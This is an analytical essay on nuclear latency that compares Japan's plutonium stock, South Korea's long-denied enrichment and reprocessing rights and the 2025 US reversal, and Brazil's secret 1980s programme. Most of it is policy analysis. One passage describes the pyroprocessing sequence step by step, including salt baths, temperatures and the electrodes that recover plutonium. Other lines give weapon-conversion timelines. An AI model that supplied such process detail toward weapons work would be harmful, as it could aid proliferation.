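At 0.7 tonnes a year, Japan would need more than sixty years to burn the plutonium it already has. Only four of its working reactors take mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission expects only the two at Takahama to load any before fiscal 2029.

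Japan persists with the plant because of its spent fuel storage problem, rather than to keep a weapons option. In 1998 the company promised Aomori that it would remove the spent fuel stored at Rokkasho if reprocessing fell through, and that fuel would have to go back to power stations that are running out of room. Japanese companies also plan to send about 400 tonnes of spent fuel to France, officially for research into reprocessing used MOX. Matsukubo, in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, sees the project mainly as a way to relieve storage pools that are almost full.

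A government with no interest in nuclear weapons could easily have accumulated Japan's plutonium through a failed technology, binding contracts and a waste problem, so the stock is weak evidence that Japan wants a bomb. Some Japanese politicians may still value the option of building one. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 that Japan should keep its nuclear power stations partly because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly.

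### How Washington came to consent

The United States did not always accept Japanese reprocessing. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, American policy turned against reprocessing in general. Japan was then finishing a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai. Much of the fuel it wanted to reprocess had come from the United States, and a 1968 agreement allowed Japan to reprocess that fuel only after both governments determined that inspectors could safeguard the material effectively. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter shelved commercial reprocessing at home, and his officials withheld their agreement on Tokai.

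Japanese ministers protested that Washington was treating them worse than West Germany, which was exempt from any such requirement as a member of Euratom, the European nuclear community. The two sides agreed that September that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years and that Japan would put off building a plant to produce pure plutonium oxide. Japanese engineers later developed a process that blends plutonium with uranium before turning it into powder, so anyone making a bomb would have to separate the two again. This is only a modest obstacle, because the IAEA assumes for planning purposes that a state could turn such a mixture into metal for a weapon in one to three weeks.

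In July 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration dropped the general objection and announced that it would not hinder reprocessing or breeder reactors in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where they posed no proliferation risk. Officials applying this policy had to judge the country before its plutonium, instead of inferring its intent from its capacity.

Until July 1988, Japan needed American approval for each shipment of spent fuel to Europe. A new agreement then gave it advance consent for thirty years to reprocess spent fuel at listed plants, bring plutonium home from Europe and burn it in reactors. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rose significantly, and to demand its material back if Japan set off a nuclear device. Some senators thought the agreement gave away too much and tried to block it, but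 they lost the vote. South Korea has sought equal terms ever since.

The US-Japan nuclear cooperation agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in July 2018. Neither government gave notice, so the agreement continued automatically, and either can now end it on six months' notice. Tokyo's legal position is therefore weaker than it was before the extension. This leverage makes it safer for Washington to wait, since it could withdraw its permission for reprocessing long before Japan had an arsenal.

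American officials have also worried about some of Japan's plutonium. In 2014 they persuaded Tokyo to give up 331 kg from a research facility at Tokai, much of it weapons-grade, and a ship took it to the United States in 2016. Also in 2016, Thomas Countryman, then the State Department's senior non-proliferation official, told senators that he would be happy to see every country stop reprocessing spent fuel. The 331 kg was less than 1% of Japan's holdings, but it included the material best suited to a bomb. A government secretly preparing to build one would have had good reason to keep it, so the handover should be stronger evidence of Japan's intentions than official statements.

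### What Japan promises and what it has done

In return for this latitude, Japan gives assurances that its Cabinet Office repeats each year. Japanese law limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. The government pledges to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and has published its holdings every year since 1994. The IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Two weeks after the American agreement renewed automatically in 2018, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock. It pledged not to let the total exceed the level at the time, about 47.3 tonnes, and asked the power companies to publish yearly plans for using their share.

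Japan has technically complied with the 2018 policy. The stock is about three tonnes smaller than it was then, and the 45 tonnes forecast for fiscal 2028 would still be under the ceiling. But the decline has stalled. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* reports that Japan loaded no MOX that year and that the total fell by only about 50 kg, through radioactive decay and small accounting changes. Japan loaded none in 2025 either. In its March opinion, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission called the companies' plan for fiscal 2026 reasonable but urged them to burn more plutonium at home and reduce what they hold abroad.

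The pledge to hold "no plutonium without a purpose" places little real limit on the amount, because a company can meet it by saying that it will burn the plutonium one day. It is hard to see when that will happen for the 21.7 tonnes in Britain, nearly half of the total. Britain closed its only commercial MOX factory after the Fukushima accident, when the plant lost its Japanese customers. Japan's Cabinet Office still says that foreign plants will turn the plutonium held abroad into fuel for Japanese reactors. This looks like a failure of industrial policy rather than concealment, since plutonium in Cumbria is of no use to a secret weapons programme in Japan.

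Japan's reporting has also had a serious lapse. In June 2014 Japanese media disclosed that the government had left 640 kg of plutonium, or 80 significant quantities, out of its voluntary declarations to the IAEA for 2011 and 2012. The plutonium was in fresh MOX fuel that a power company had loaded into a reactor at Genkai during a shutdown in March 2011 and removed unused two years later. Officials had reasoned that fuel inside a reactor counted as in use. The plutonium stayed under IAEA safeguards throughout, but other governments read the declarations, which exist to build confidence. Japan has since changed its declaration form to expressly count unused fuel in a reactor core.

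Japan has also begun to publish less detail about its plutonium. Matsukubo, who writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes that the government used to break the stock down by facility and by stage of processing. Since its figures for the end of 2022, it has merged the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel with those of the state research agency and sorted the material only by broad type. The Cabinet Office replies that it publishes more than the international guidelines require. Both are right, but the change will make it harder for outsiders to track Rokkasho's output once the plant opens.

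Older evidence is more troubling. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and three months later Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told President Lyndon Johnson that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. In 1967 Sato announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Yet between 1967 and 1970 his cabinet's intelligence office secretly had a group of scholars study whether Japan could and should build a bomb. They found that it could make a small number of plutonium weapons, but advised against it because of the cost, diplomatic isolation and a crowded country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. In 1969 a foreign ministry paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons but always keep the economic and technical potential to produce them. Hong Yunxin, a Shanghai lecturer, quotes that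 paper in *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (Global Times, 2026) as proof of an undeclared fourth principle.

The paper is good evidence that some officials wanted to hedge, but weaker evidence of why Japan has its plutonium stock. Most of the plutonium came from contracts that private companies signed years later, for reasons that did not depend on the paper. The scholars advised Japan to stay non-nuclear, and it did.

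In *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), political scientist Tristan Volpe offers another explanation of what Japanese leaders wanted from their nuclear potential. He argues that governments often stop short of a bomb because the possibility of building one wins them concessions. On his account, Japanese leaders played up the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s to raise some doubt among American officials about Japan's intentions and press the United States into returning Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Washington agreed in 1969 to give the islands back. It also had other reasons to agree, since Japanese anger over the occupation was endangering the alliance, so the effect of the nuclear hints is hard to isolate.

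Such a bargain works only if the other side believes that the concession will end the danger. Volpe reasons that a state can bargain most effectively when it first acquires the technology, because a larger capability makes its promise of restraint harder to believe. By that logic, 44 tonnes of plutonium gives Japan little extra bargaining power and means it must do much more to reassure other states. He thinks domestic politics made Japan's promise credible, because governing coalitions came to depend on the country staying non-nuclear. If so, Japan's current debate over the three principles matters to American as well as Chinese observers.

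### What changed for Beijing

Chinese officials complained about Japan's plutonium well before 2026, but their language hardened that year. At the spring review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's delegation said that a nuclear-armed Japan had become a real threat since Sanae Takaichi's government took office, according to 人民日报海外版's *日本拥核问题已是现实威胁* (2026). On 25 June the defence ministry's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons a "real, rather than potential, threat" in remarks that appear in China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026). He said that Japan had stockpiled far more plutonium than its civilian sector needed, and that 44.4 tonnes would let it make many warheads quickly.

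Japan's own figures support Zhang's point about civilian need, but he was vague about the number of warheads. The figure of 5,500 comes from Hong's opinion article in the Global Times, not from the Chinese government, and includes the plutonium held in Britain and France. Hong also calls the three principles the last red line between Japan and a bomb, which leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the inspectors and the American consent on which Japan's fuel cycle depends.

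Japan's plutonium stockpile cannot explain why a potential threat became a real one, because it was the same size at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and smaller than in 2018. Japan's politics had changed much more. Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, and in November she said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law might allow its forces to join the fighting. In December an official in her office told reporters anonymously that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government responded by restating its three non-nuclear principles.

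Japan's government has begun to qualify its three non-nuclear principles. Takaichi had long objected to the third, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, and she called it unrealistic in a 2024 book (洪, 2026, *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾*). On 14 October 2026 she told parliament that her government still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording in three security documents due for revision by the end of the year (Xinhua, 2026, *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles*). By November the leading option was to keep all three principles and add an exception for emergencies. The precedent is a 2010 statement by the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, that if Japan's security ever depended on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call, the government of the day would have to decide and answer to the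 public for it (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies*).

The matter was still undecided in early December. The government was also considering removing a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its rules on arms exports (Xinhua, *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document*, 2026). On 6 December the ruling party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, declined to rule out the emergency exception, which his Communist counterpart called absolutely unacceptable (林, *视频丨日本在野党高层强调应坚持“无核三原则*, 2026).

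In *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, Lu (2026) describes the proposed exception for nuclear-armed American ships as the easiest first step towards a nuclear Japan. But Japan would not own or control the weapons on those ships, and the proposal does not involve Japanese plutonium. Lu concedes that Tokyo secretly let nuclear-armed American vessels call at its ports under certain conditions during the Cold War, and no Japanese bomb followed. The exception is very weak evidence of a Japanese weapons programme, because although a government that wanted its own weapons might use it to wear down public resistance, one that wanted to keep relying on America's would have a more direct reason to adopt it.

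It is better evidence for the broader charge Zhang made when he urged Japan not to seek nuclear weapons "in any form". He objected to plans for hosting American weapons as well as to a Japanese bomb. Takaichi rejects both a Japanese arsenal and nuclear sharing, according to the disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (川崎 (2026), in *非核三原則と原潜*), though her coalition partner wants to start considering sharing. American and Chinese officials are therefore partly assessing different things. A port call by an American submarine would reassure Washington about Japan's intentions and alarm Beijing about its own security, and both reactions would be reasonable.

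Japan defends its plutonium by citing its law and inspections. Its Cabinet Office points to the IAEA's broader conclusion and adds that the plutonium in Europe is unlikely to raise concern because it will return only as fuel. This is a strong answer to the claim that Japan is pursuing a weapon now. It is a much weaker answer to Zhang's point about how quickly Japan could build warheads, which concerns a future government that might leave the treaty.

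Chinese officials have reasons to be alarmed more easily than American ones. Japan invaded China in the 1930s and lies within easy missile range of it. A Japanese bomb would harm China far more than the United States, and Beijing, unlike Washington, has no supply agreement to suspend and no troops in Japan. These reasons do not justify leaving out contrary evidence. Zhang listed the stock and the politics but did not mention inspections, the 331 kg that Japan surrendered, or the fall in the total since 2018. He was also speaking for a government in open dispute with Tokyo over Taiwan, so his words may not reflect what Chinese analysts privately believe.

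### When the plutonium is Chinese

American officials have made much the same argument about China. China has built a fast breeder reactor on the coast of Fujian, with initial fuel from Russia, and is building a second there. It is also building reprocessing plants in Gansu, in the west. Beijing describes these projects as civilian, but in its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing probably intends to use the new plants to make material for warheads. John Plumb, then an assistant secretary of defence, told a congressional hearing that year that "breeder reactors are plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons".

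Plumb, like Zhang, infers purpose directly from equipment. Taken literally, his remark would also apply to Monju and Joyo. Monju surrounded its core with a blanket of uranium-238, as breeders generally do, and the plutonium that forms there can be purer than a bomb-maker needs. Yet Washington did not treat Monju as a weapons plant, and an American company, TerraPower, has worked with Japan's atomic energy agency on fast reactors since 2022.

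A better reason for suspicion, and one that doesn't depend on China's being a rival, is that its growing arsenal will need more plutonium. Independent researchers estimate that China made about three tonnes of plutonium for weapons before it stopped in the late 1980s. At 4 kg each, that is enough for about 750 warheads, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China already has nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to keep them, so the doubt is about where new plutonium will go rather than whether China wants a bomb. The same plants could supply both warheads and power reactors. The civilian explanation is plausible too, because China has a large and growing fleet of power reactors and has planned to recycle their fuel since the 1980s.

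China has made the question harder to settle by no longer reporting its own civilian plutonium. China, Japan and the United States were among nine countries that began work in 1994 on common guidelines for these reports. China's last declaration gave about 41 kg for the end of 2016, and Japan's Cabinet Office lists its stock for the end of 2024 as "Unreported". The declarations are voluntary, so China has broken no treaty. But it stopped filing them as it expanded both its reprocessing and its arsenal, and a government that wanted civilian plutonium for warheads would have more reason to stop than one that did not. Japan left out 640 kg for two years and then corrected its form, whereas China has published nothing for nearly a decade, so even an observer equally wary of both governments would have to treat China's silence as stronger evidence of military intent than Japan's omission.

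## Why did the United States refuse South Korea, an ally, for decades?

From the 1970s until 2025, American governments of both parties refused to let South Korea enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, though they allowed Japan to do both. American troops have helped defend South Korea since 1950, it has had the Additional Protocol in force since 2004, and only four countries produce more nuclear power. The alliance was not enough to excuse a nuclear surplus, and Washington had some reason to be wary, because South Korea had once tried to build a bomb while under American protection.

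### The weapons programme of the 1970s

In 1969 President Richard Nixon told Asian allies to take on more of their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and began a secret weapons programme. His officials arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and negotiated with Canada for the type of research reactor India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. South Korea had no working power reactor at the time, so it had almost no civilian use for a reprocessing plant.

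*Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) describes how Washington used its technical help as leverage, and treats South Korea's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 as a turning point. But Park's government was still pursuing the French plant months after joining. That June, Park told an American columnist that South Korea would have to develop its own weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection. In late 1975, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned Korean officials that buying the plant would endanger loans for their power reactors and the wider security partnership. Seoul gave up the purchase in January 1976, which is better evidence of a change of course than joining the treaty. The CIA later reported that Park suspended the weapons project in December 1976, though some related research may have continued until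 his assassination in 1979.

Formal commitments also helped keep South Korea away from enrichment and reprocessing. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed in 1972 and revised in 1974, gave Washington a say over what it did with American-supplied fuel. Such agreements are called 123 agreements, after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. In a joint declaration that took effect in 1992, North and South Korea promised not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. South Korea built none, though North Korea went on to use both technologies for its weapons programme.

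### A different way to recycle fuel

South Korean scientists hoped to avoid the problem with pyroprocessing, which treats spent fuel with molten salt and electric current instead of acid. Operators first cut open the fuel rods and heat the ceramic pellets until they crumble to powder, which drives off some radioactive gases. In a step called electroreduction, they lower the powder into molten lithium chloride at about 650°C and pass a current through it to remove the oxygen, leaving metal. In a second bath, at about 500°C, the current carries uranium out of the metal and deposits it on a solid electrode. Operators then switch to an electrode of liquid cadmium, which collects the plutonium along with neptunium, americium, curium and some remaining uranium. They boil off the cadmium and cast the mixture into fuel for a fast reactor. Most of the other waste stays in the salt.

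Seoul argued that pyroprocessing was not reprocessing, because it never separates plutonium on its own. The elements mixed with the plutonium give off heat and radiation, which would make the product harder to steal or use in a bomb. American scientists had once made much the same case. Argonne National Laboratory developed much of the technology for a fast reactor programme that Congress cancelled in 1994, and the United States and South Korea began joint research on it in the early 2000s.

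American officials then changed their minds. Duyeon Kim's *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement* (2014) recounts how the US Department of Energy decided under George W. Bush that pyroprocessing is reprocessing, and how the Obama administration told Seoul so when talks on a new agreement began in 2010. In 2009, specialists from several American national laboratories, led by Robert Bari of Brookhaven, had compared pyroprocessing and other alternatives with conventional reprocessing. They found that the alternatives reduced risk only modestly, and mostly the risk of theft by terrorists or other non-state groups. A government that owned the plant would have the skills and shielded rooms to purify the mixture, which is far less radioactive than the spent fuel it came from.

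Inspectors would also have difficulty measuring the plutonium. In a conventional plant, they can sample the fuel once acid has dissolved it into a uniform liquid. A pyroprocessing plant has no equivalent stage, and material clings to the electrodes and the salt. A plant that treated 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year would handle about a tonne of plutonium, so a 1% measurement error would be 10 kg, more than a significant quantity.

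The laboratories' objection is persuasive when the concern is misuse by the state itself. Pyroprocessing would make theft harder, but Washington had little reason to fear theft from a South Korean plant.

### What the 2015 agreement settled

In 2011 the two governments postponed the argument by starting a ten-year joint study of whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, economic and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. Robert Einhorn, the former chief American negotiator, described the US position in 2013 as "not now" rather than "no, never".

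The new 123 agreement, in force since November 2015, followed the same approach. According to *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (Kim and Hibbs, 2015), it let South Korea carry out electroreduction as research. That stage does not separate the plutonium from the uranium. South Korea could also send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, but would need American consent to bring the plutonium back as MOX. A joint commission would consider whether to allow enrichment up to 20%.

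None of this led to permission. The commission last met in August 2018, as diplomats' attention was taken up by a dispute over reactor designs between the American reactor company Westinghouse and South Korea's state nuclear operator. In 2021 South Korea's science ministry reported that the joint study's findings on whether pyroprocessing was feasible were largely inconclusive.

The 123 agreement restricted what South Korea could do with US material and technology, but it did not ban enrichment outright, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* points out. In principle, Seoul could have enriched other countries' uranium in a plant of its own design, but doing so would have broken the 1992 declaration and risked a quarrel with its protector. South Korea therefore held back more because of the alliance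 than because of the agreement's wording.

### Parity with Japan

South Korean officials complain that Washington gave Japan long-term advance consent to reprocess but will not give South Korea the same. According to Kim, South Koreans came to see the issue as a measure of their country's standing. Washington had accepted reprocessing in India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by 2014 it was preparing to let Iran keep some enrichment. Many South Koreans concluded that the United States trusted them less than it trusted India or Iran. Some would have been satisfied if Washington had recognised their right to reprocess and enrich while trusting Seoul not to use it. That position makes sense as a demand for respect, but an unused right would not have improved the country's fuel supply.

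The practical case is stronger for enrichment than for reprocessing. South Korea imports all its enriched uranium, and Orta reports that 45% of it came from Russia in 2024. A domestic plant would reduce dependence on Russia, but so would buying from the United States. South Korea's nuclear operator has signed a ten-year contract with the American enrichment company Centrus. Park (2026) reports in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* that an American official visiting South Korea in October 2026 said Washington had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply American and foreign reactors.

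Reprocessing is meant to relieve crowded storage pools. South Korea had about 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel in 2024, and two of its oldest power stations are expected to run out of storage space by the early 2030s. Pyroprocessing, a form of reprocessing, could hardly help by then, since the country has neither a commercial plant nor the fast reactors that would burn the recovered material. Steel and concrete storage casks, which South Korean companies already make, would help by then.

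The case against parity rests partly on South Korean interest in nuclear weapons. A letter to President Trump released by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites surveys in which as many as 70% of South Koreans supported an independent nuclear arsenal, and the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, put the figure at about 76% in 2025. Support was lower, at only about a third, among the South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024. But President Yoon Suk Yeol had raised the idea in 2023, and the Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) finds that the desire for nuclear latency, once found mainly among conservatives, now spans the political spectrum.

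Japanese polls have usually found large majorities against a national bomb. An impartial observer could therefore reasonably start by assuming that South Korea is more likely than Japan to intend to build one. South Korea would also take longer to do so. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Korea Economic Institute that South Korea would need more than two years just to make the fissile material, whereas Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year. Decades of U.S. refusal account for much of that difference.

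### Why Washington kept refusing

The United States would probably have refused South Korea even if its record had been cleaner. That record includes Park's programme and undeclared experiments disclosed in 2004, but in 2015 Kim and Hibbs wrote that Washington was not worried that Seoul would use enrichment or reprocessing to make weapons, because the United States was committed to its defence. The United Arab Emirates had no history of seeking a bomb, and it still had to renounce both technologies to get its American agreement in 2009.

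American officials talked more about precedent. They expected that if South Korea received consent, other partners would demand it too, and Washington would struggle to justify refusing them. Events in July 2026 supported this argument, which had until then looked like a convenient excuse. The United States signed an agreement that left Saudi Arabia room to pursue enrichment, and within days The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited the deal as grounds for upgrading South Korea's rights. The officials had worried about the opposite order, in which an exception for South Korea would lead other partners to demand their own.

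Japan's exemption came mostly from timing. American policy generally allowed both technologies only to nuclear-armed states and to countries that already had the plants and a good record. Under such a rule, a government can treat two allies differently even if it trusts them equally. Suppose it sees a 2% chance that each wants a bomb, and that a bomb would do 500 units of harm, so the expected harm from each ally is 10 units. Forcing one ally to close a finished plant would do 20 units of harm through wasted money and resentment, while refusing the other a plant it has not built would do 5. The government should tolerate the first plant, because closing it would do more harm than the expected harm from a bomb, and prevent the second, because refusing it would do less.

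The rule is less neutral than it looks, because Washington helped decide which countries had a plant. It stopped South Korea's purchase of a French plant in January 1976, then agreed in September 1977 to let Japan start up Tokai, which also used French technology. Tokai was nearly complete and South Korea's plant was only planned, but American officials had moved so quickly against the South Korean plant because of Park's secret programme. The difference between the two countries in 2015, which looked like one of timing, was therefore partly the result of an earlier judgment about intent.

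North Korea gave Washington another reason to refuse, one that did not apply to Japan. American officials feared that a South Korean plant would end what remained of the 1992 declaration, which they wanted to keep as a basis for talks if the North ever agreed to disarm. This argument weakened with each North Korean nuclear test, of which there had been three by 2013. By then, the South's compliance seemed to achieve little beyond denying the North an excuse.

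The United States could keep refusing because it had leverage over South Korea. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, which would explain why fewer have started them since the late 1970s even though sanctions rarely stop programmes already under way. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws cutting off aid to many countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Leaders who depended on American trade and protection could now see that a weapons programme would put both at risk, so they did not begin one. Those who went ahead mostly led isolated states with little to lose, so sanctions on them failed.

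Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. His account fits the events of 1975 well, since Sneider threatened the loans and the partnership that South Korea needed most. It is harder to show that the same threat kept later governments from trying again, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained many members over the same decades, and South Korea became a democracy with export industries that would have suffered under anyone's sanctions.

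The general policy against new plants, together with South Korea's late start, accounts for most of the difference between Washington's treatment of South Korea and Japan. The 1970s programme matters mainly because it caused some of that delay. South Korea's dependence made it easy for Washington to refuse, but it doesn't explain why Washington wanted to, and the same leverage would have worked on Japan.

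### The reversal of 2025

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Energy Department put South Korea on its list of "sensitive countries". Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, defines these as states that pose a proliferation risk, and notes that Yoon, then facing impeachment for declaring martial law, had suggested that South Korea might need nuclear weapons. The listing is weaker evidence of distrust than it sounds, because South Korea was in the lowest category and its foreign ministry attributed the decision to security lapses at American laboratories. One contractor had tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software belonging to the Idaho laboratory.

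Less than a year later, Washington announced a reversal of its policy. Trump met South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, on 29 October 2025, and in November the White House said in a fact sheet that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The United States also approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to help find fuel for them.

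The wording falls well short of consent, because it makes the process subject to American law and the existing 123 agreement and does not commit Washington to supply submarine technology or fuel. The 123 agreement bans military use of the material it covers, so the submarines need a separate deal. Orta adds that South Korea would need special arrangements with the IAEA, because inspectors cannot check fuel inside a submarine's reactor as they would in a power station. South Korea's navy plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20%, which is less useful for weapons than the fuel in American submarines but much closer to weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel.

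In a January 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, four Democratic senators objected to concessions to Seoul. They accepted that Lee was not calling for nuclear weapons but warned that a latent capability would destabilise the peninsula and encourage an arms race. They also feared that the concessions would make it harder to refuse Saudi Arabia. They asked Trump to insist on the "gold standard", a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess. Earlier administrations had obtained this promise from the Emirates but had not demanded it of South Korea.

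Formal talks began in Seoul on 2 June 2026, months later than planned. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, United States continue security talks* attributes the delay to slow South Korean legislation for a promised $350 billion investment in the United States and to American complaints about Seoul's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. South Korea reportedly wants advance consent like Japan's. Its foreign ministry described the enrichment plans as "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and said the submarines would follow a separate legal track, according to The Express Tribune's *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026).

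The next round, planned for July, still had no date late that month (Prokerala, *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio*, 2026). *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026) reported that the two sides were arguing in September over a pyroprocessing venture, which American negotiators wanted to tie to South Korea's investment. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Choi Byung-hyuk, a retired South Korean general, expects their stronger support for non-proliferation to make the submarine talks harder (Park, *S. Korea must engage separately with Democratic Congress, Republican administration*, 2026). A revised 123 agreement would also have to go before Congress. South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, arrived in Washington on 8 December hoping to revive the talks, and said the issues had seen "little progress" over the past year (The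 Korea Times, *Nat'l security adviser seeks fresh momentum on key security issues*, 2026).

### What changed in 2025

The American reversal would be hard to justify as a response to better evidence about South Korea's intentions. Enrichment and reprocessing carried the same weapons risk in November 2025 as a year earlier, and no new inspection had shown South Korea to be safer. Lee's replacement of Yoon was mildly reassuring, but public support for a bomb was at or near its highest level, and South Koreans increasingly doubted American protection, the same worry that had led Park to start his programme.

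The United States had more to lose by refusing than before. The promise on enrichment was part of a bargain that also covered tariffs and the $350 billion. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that investment delays held up the security talks. The United States also wants to quadruple its nuclear power capacity by 2050 and needs South Korean companies to supply equipment that few American firms can make. American companies are planning commercial plants to recycle spent fuel at home, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that nobody needs the technology.

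Trump may also have thought a South Korean bomb would do less harm than his predecessors believed. As a candidate in 2016, he suggested that South Korea might be better off with its own nuclear weapons. Hecker pointed out that if Americans stopped punishing such a decision, South Korea would lose one of its main reasons not to make it. On Miller's account, this loss is the most serious consequence of the reversal, because the threat of punishment restrains an ally only while its leaders believe Washington would carry it out.

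## Why was Brazil's enrichment tolerated with limited inspection?

South Korea lost its reprocessing plant partly because of President Park's secret project. Brazil's armed forces ran a longer and more successful secret programme, yet Brazil kept the resulting centrifuges. It has never accepted the Additional Protocol, and it hides parts of its machines from inspectors. American officials have sometimes objected to the secrecy, but they have not treated it as a sign that Brazil wants a bomb. Alliance with the United States explains this poorly, because Brazil hosts no American garrison, buys enriched uranium from Russia and often opposes Washington in public.

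### The parallel programme

In 1975 Brazil's military government agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. The Carter administration pressed both countries to drop the enrichment part, but they refused. The German method never gave Brazil a working plant. In the late 1970s President João Figueiredo approved a secret effort, known as the parallel programme, that was separate from the official civilian one.

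According to Morrison, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Brazil's air force studied laser enrichment, the army worked on graphite reactors, and the navy built centrifuges with a research institute in São Paulo. Only the navy, which wanted fuel for a submarine, made much progress. Its team built a first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984, and in September 1987 the navy announced that it had enriched uranium.

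The air force's work is much harder to explain as peaceful. At its Cachimbo base in the Amazon it had a shaft about 300 metres deep, apparently for testing a nuclear explosive underground. President Fernando Collor went there in 1990 and symbolically began to fill it in. A congressional inquiry that year reportedly found designs for two devices, one with a yield of 12 kilotons and the other of 20 to 30. José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, said in 2005 that the military had tried to build a bomb and that he had stopped it. A former head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission replied that the work had gone on until 1990.

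Kassenova's *An Evolving Identity* (2014), which drew on two years of interviews with officials, experts and industry figures, found that Brazil's elites still disagreed about whether this amounted to a weapons programme. Nobody has shown that Brazil made a weapon, and the most highly enriched uranium it reportedly announced in the 1980s was a small amount at 20%. Still, few governments would dig such a shaft without an interest in nuclear explosives, so the shaft is stronger evidence of intent than anything in Japan's plutonium accounts.

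However, this is evidence about a military government that gave up power in 1985. The 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and an elected president later exposed the shaft himself. Brazil had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret work did not violate it. When Brazil joined in 1998, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said this would have been unthinkable 15 years earlier, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

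Brazil's armed forces kept a role in nuclear technology. Morrison cites the political scientist Michael Barletta's view that they tacitly traded the theoretical option of a bomb for keeping that role. The navy designed and installed the centrifuges at the civilian enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Kassenova found that Brazil is the only state without nuclear weapons whose military leases enrichment technology to the civilian programme. An observer who already distrusted Brazil could see this arrangement as strong grounds for suspicion.

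### Inspection by a rival

Argentina had the most to fear from a Brazilian bomb. It also had a secret enrichment programme, by one estimate ten years ahead of Brazil's. Some analysts think Brazil's generals wanted the technology mainly to deter Argentina, by showing that they could match any bomb it built. Each country's plants therefore gave the other a reason to keep going.

The two governments began to break this cycle before they had any formal inspections. Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and in 1988 President Raúl Alfonsín attended the opening of Aramar, the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site in São Paulo state. In July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

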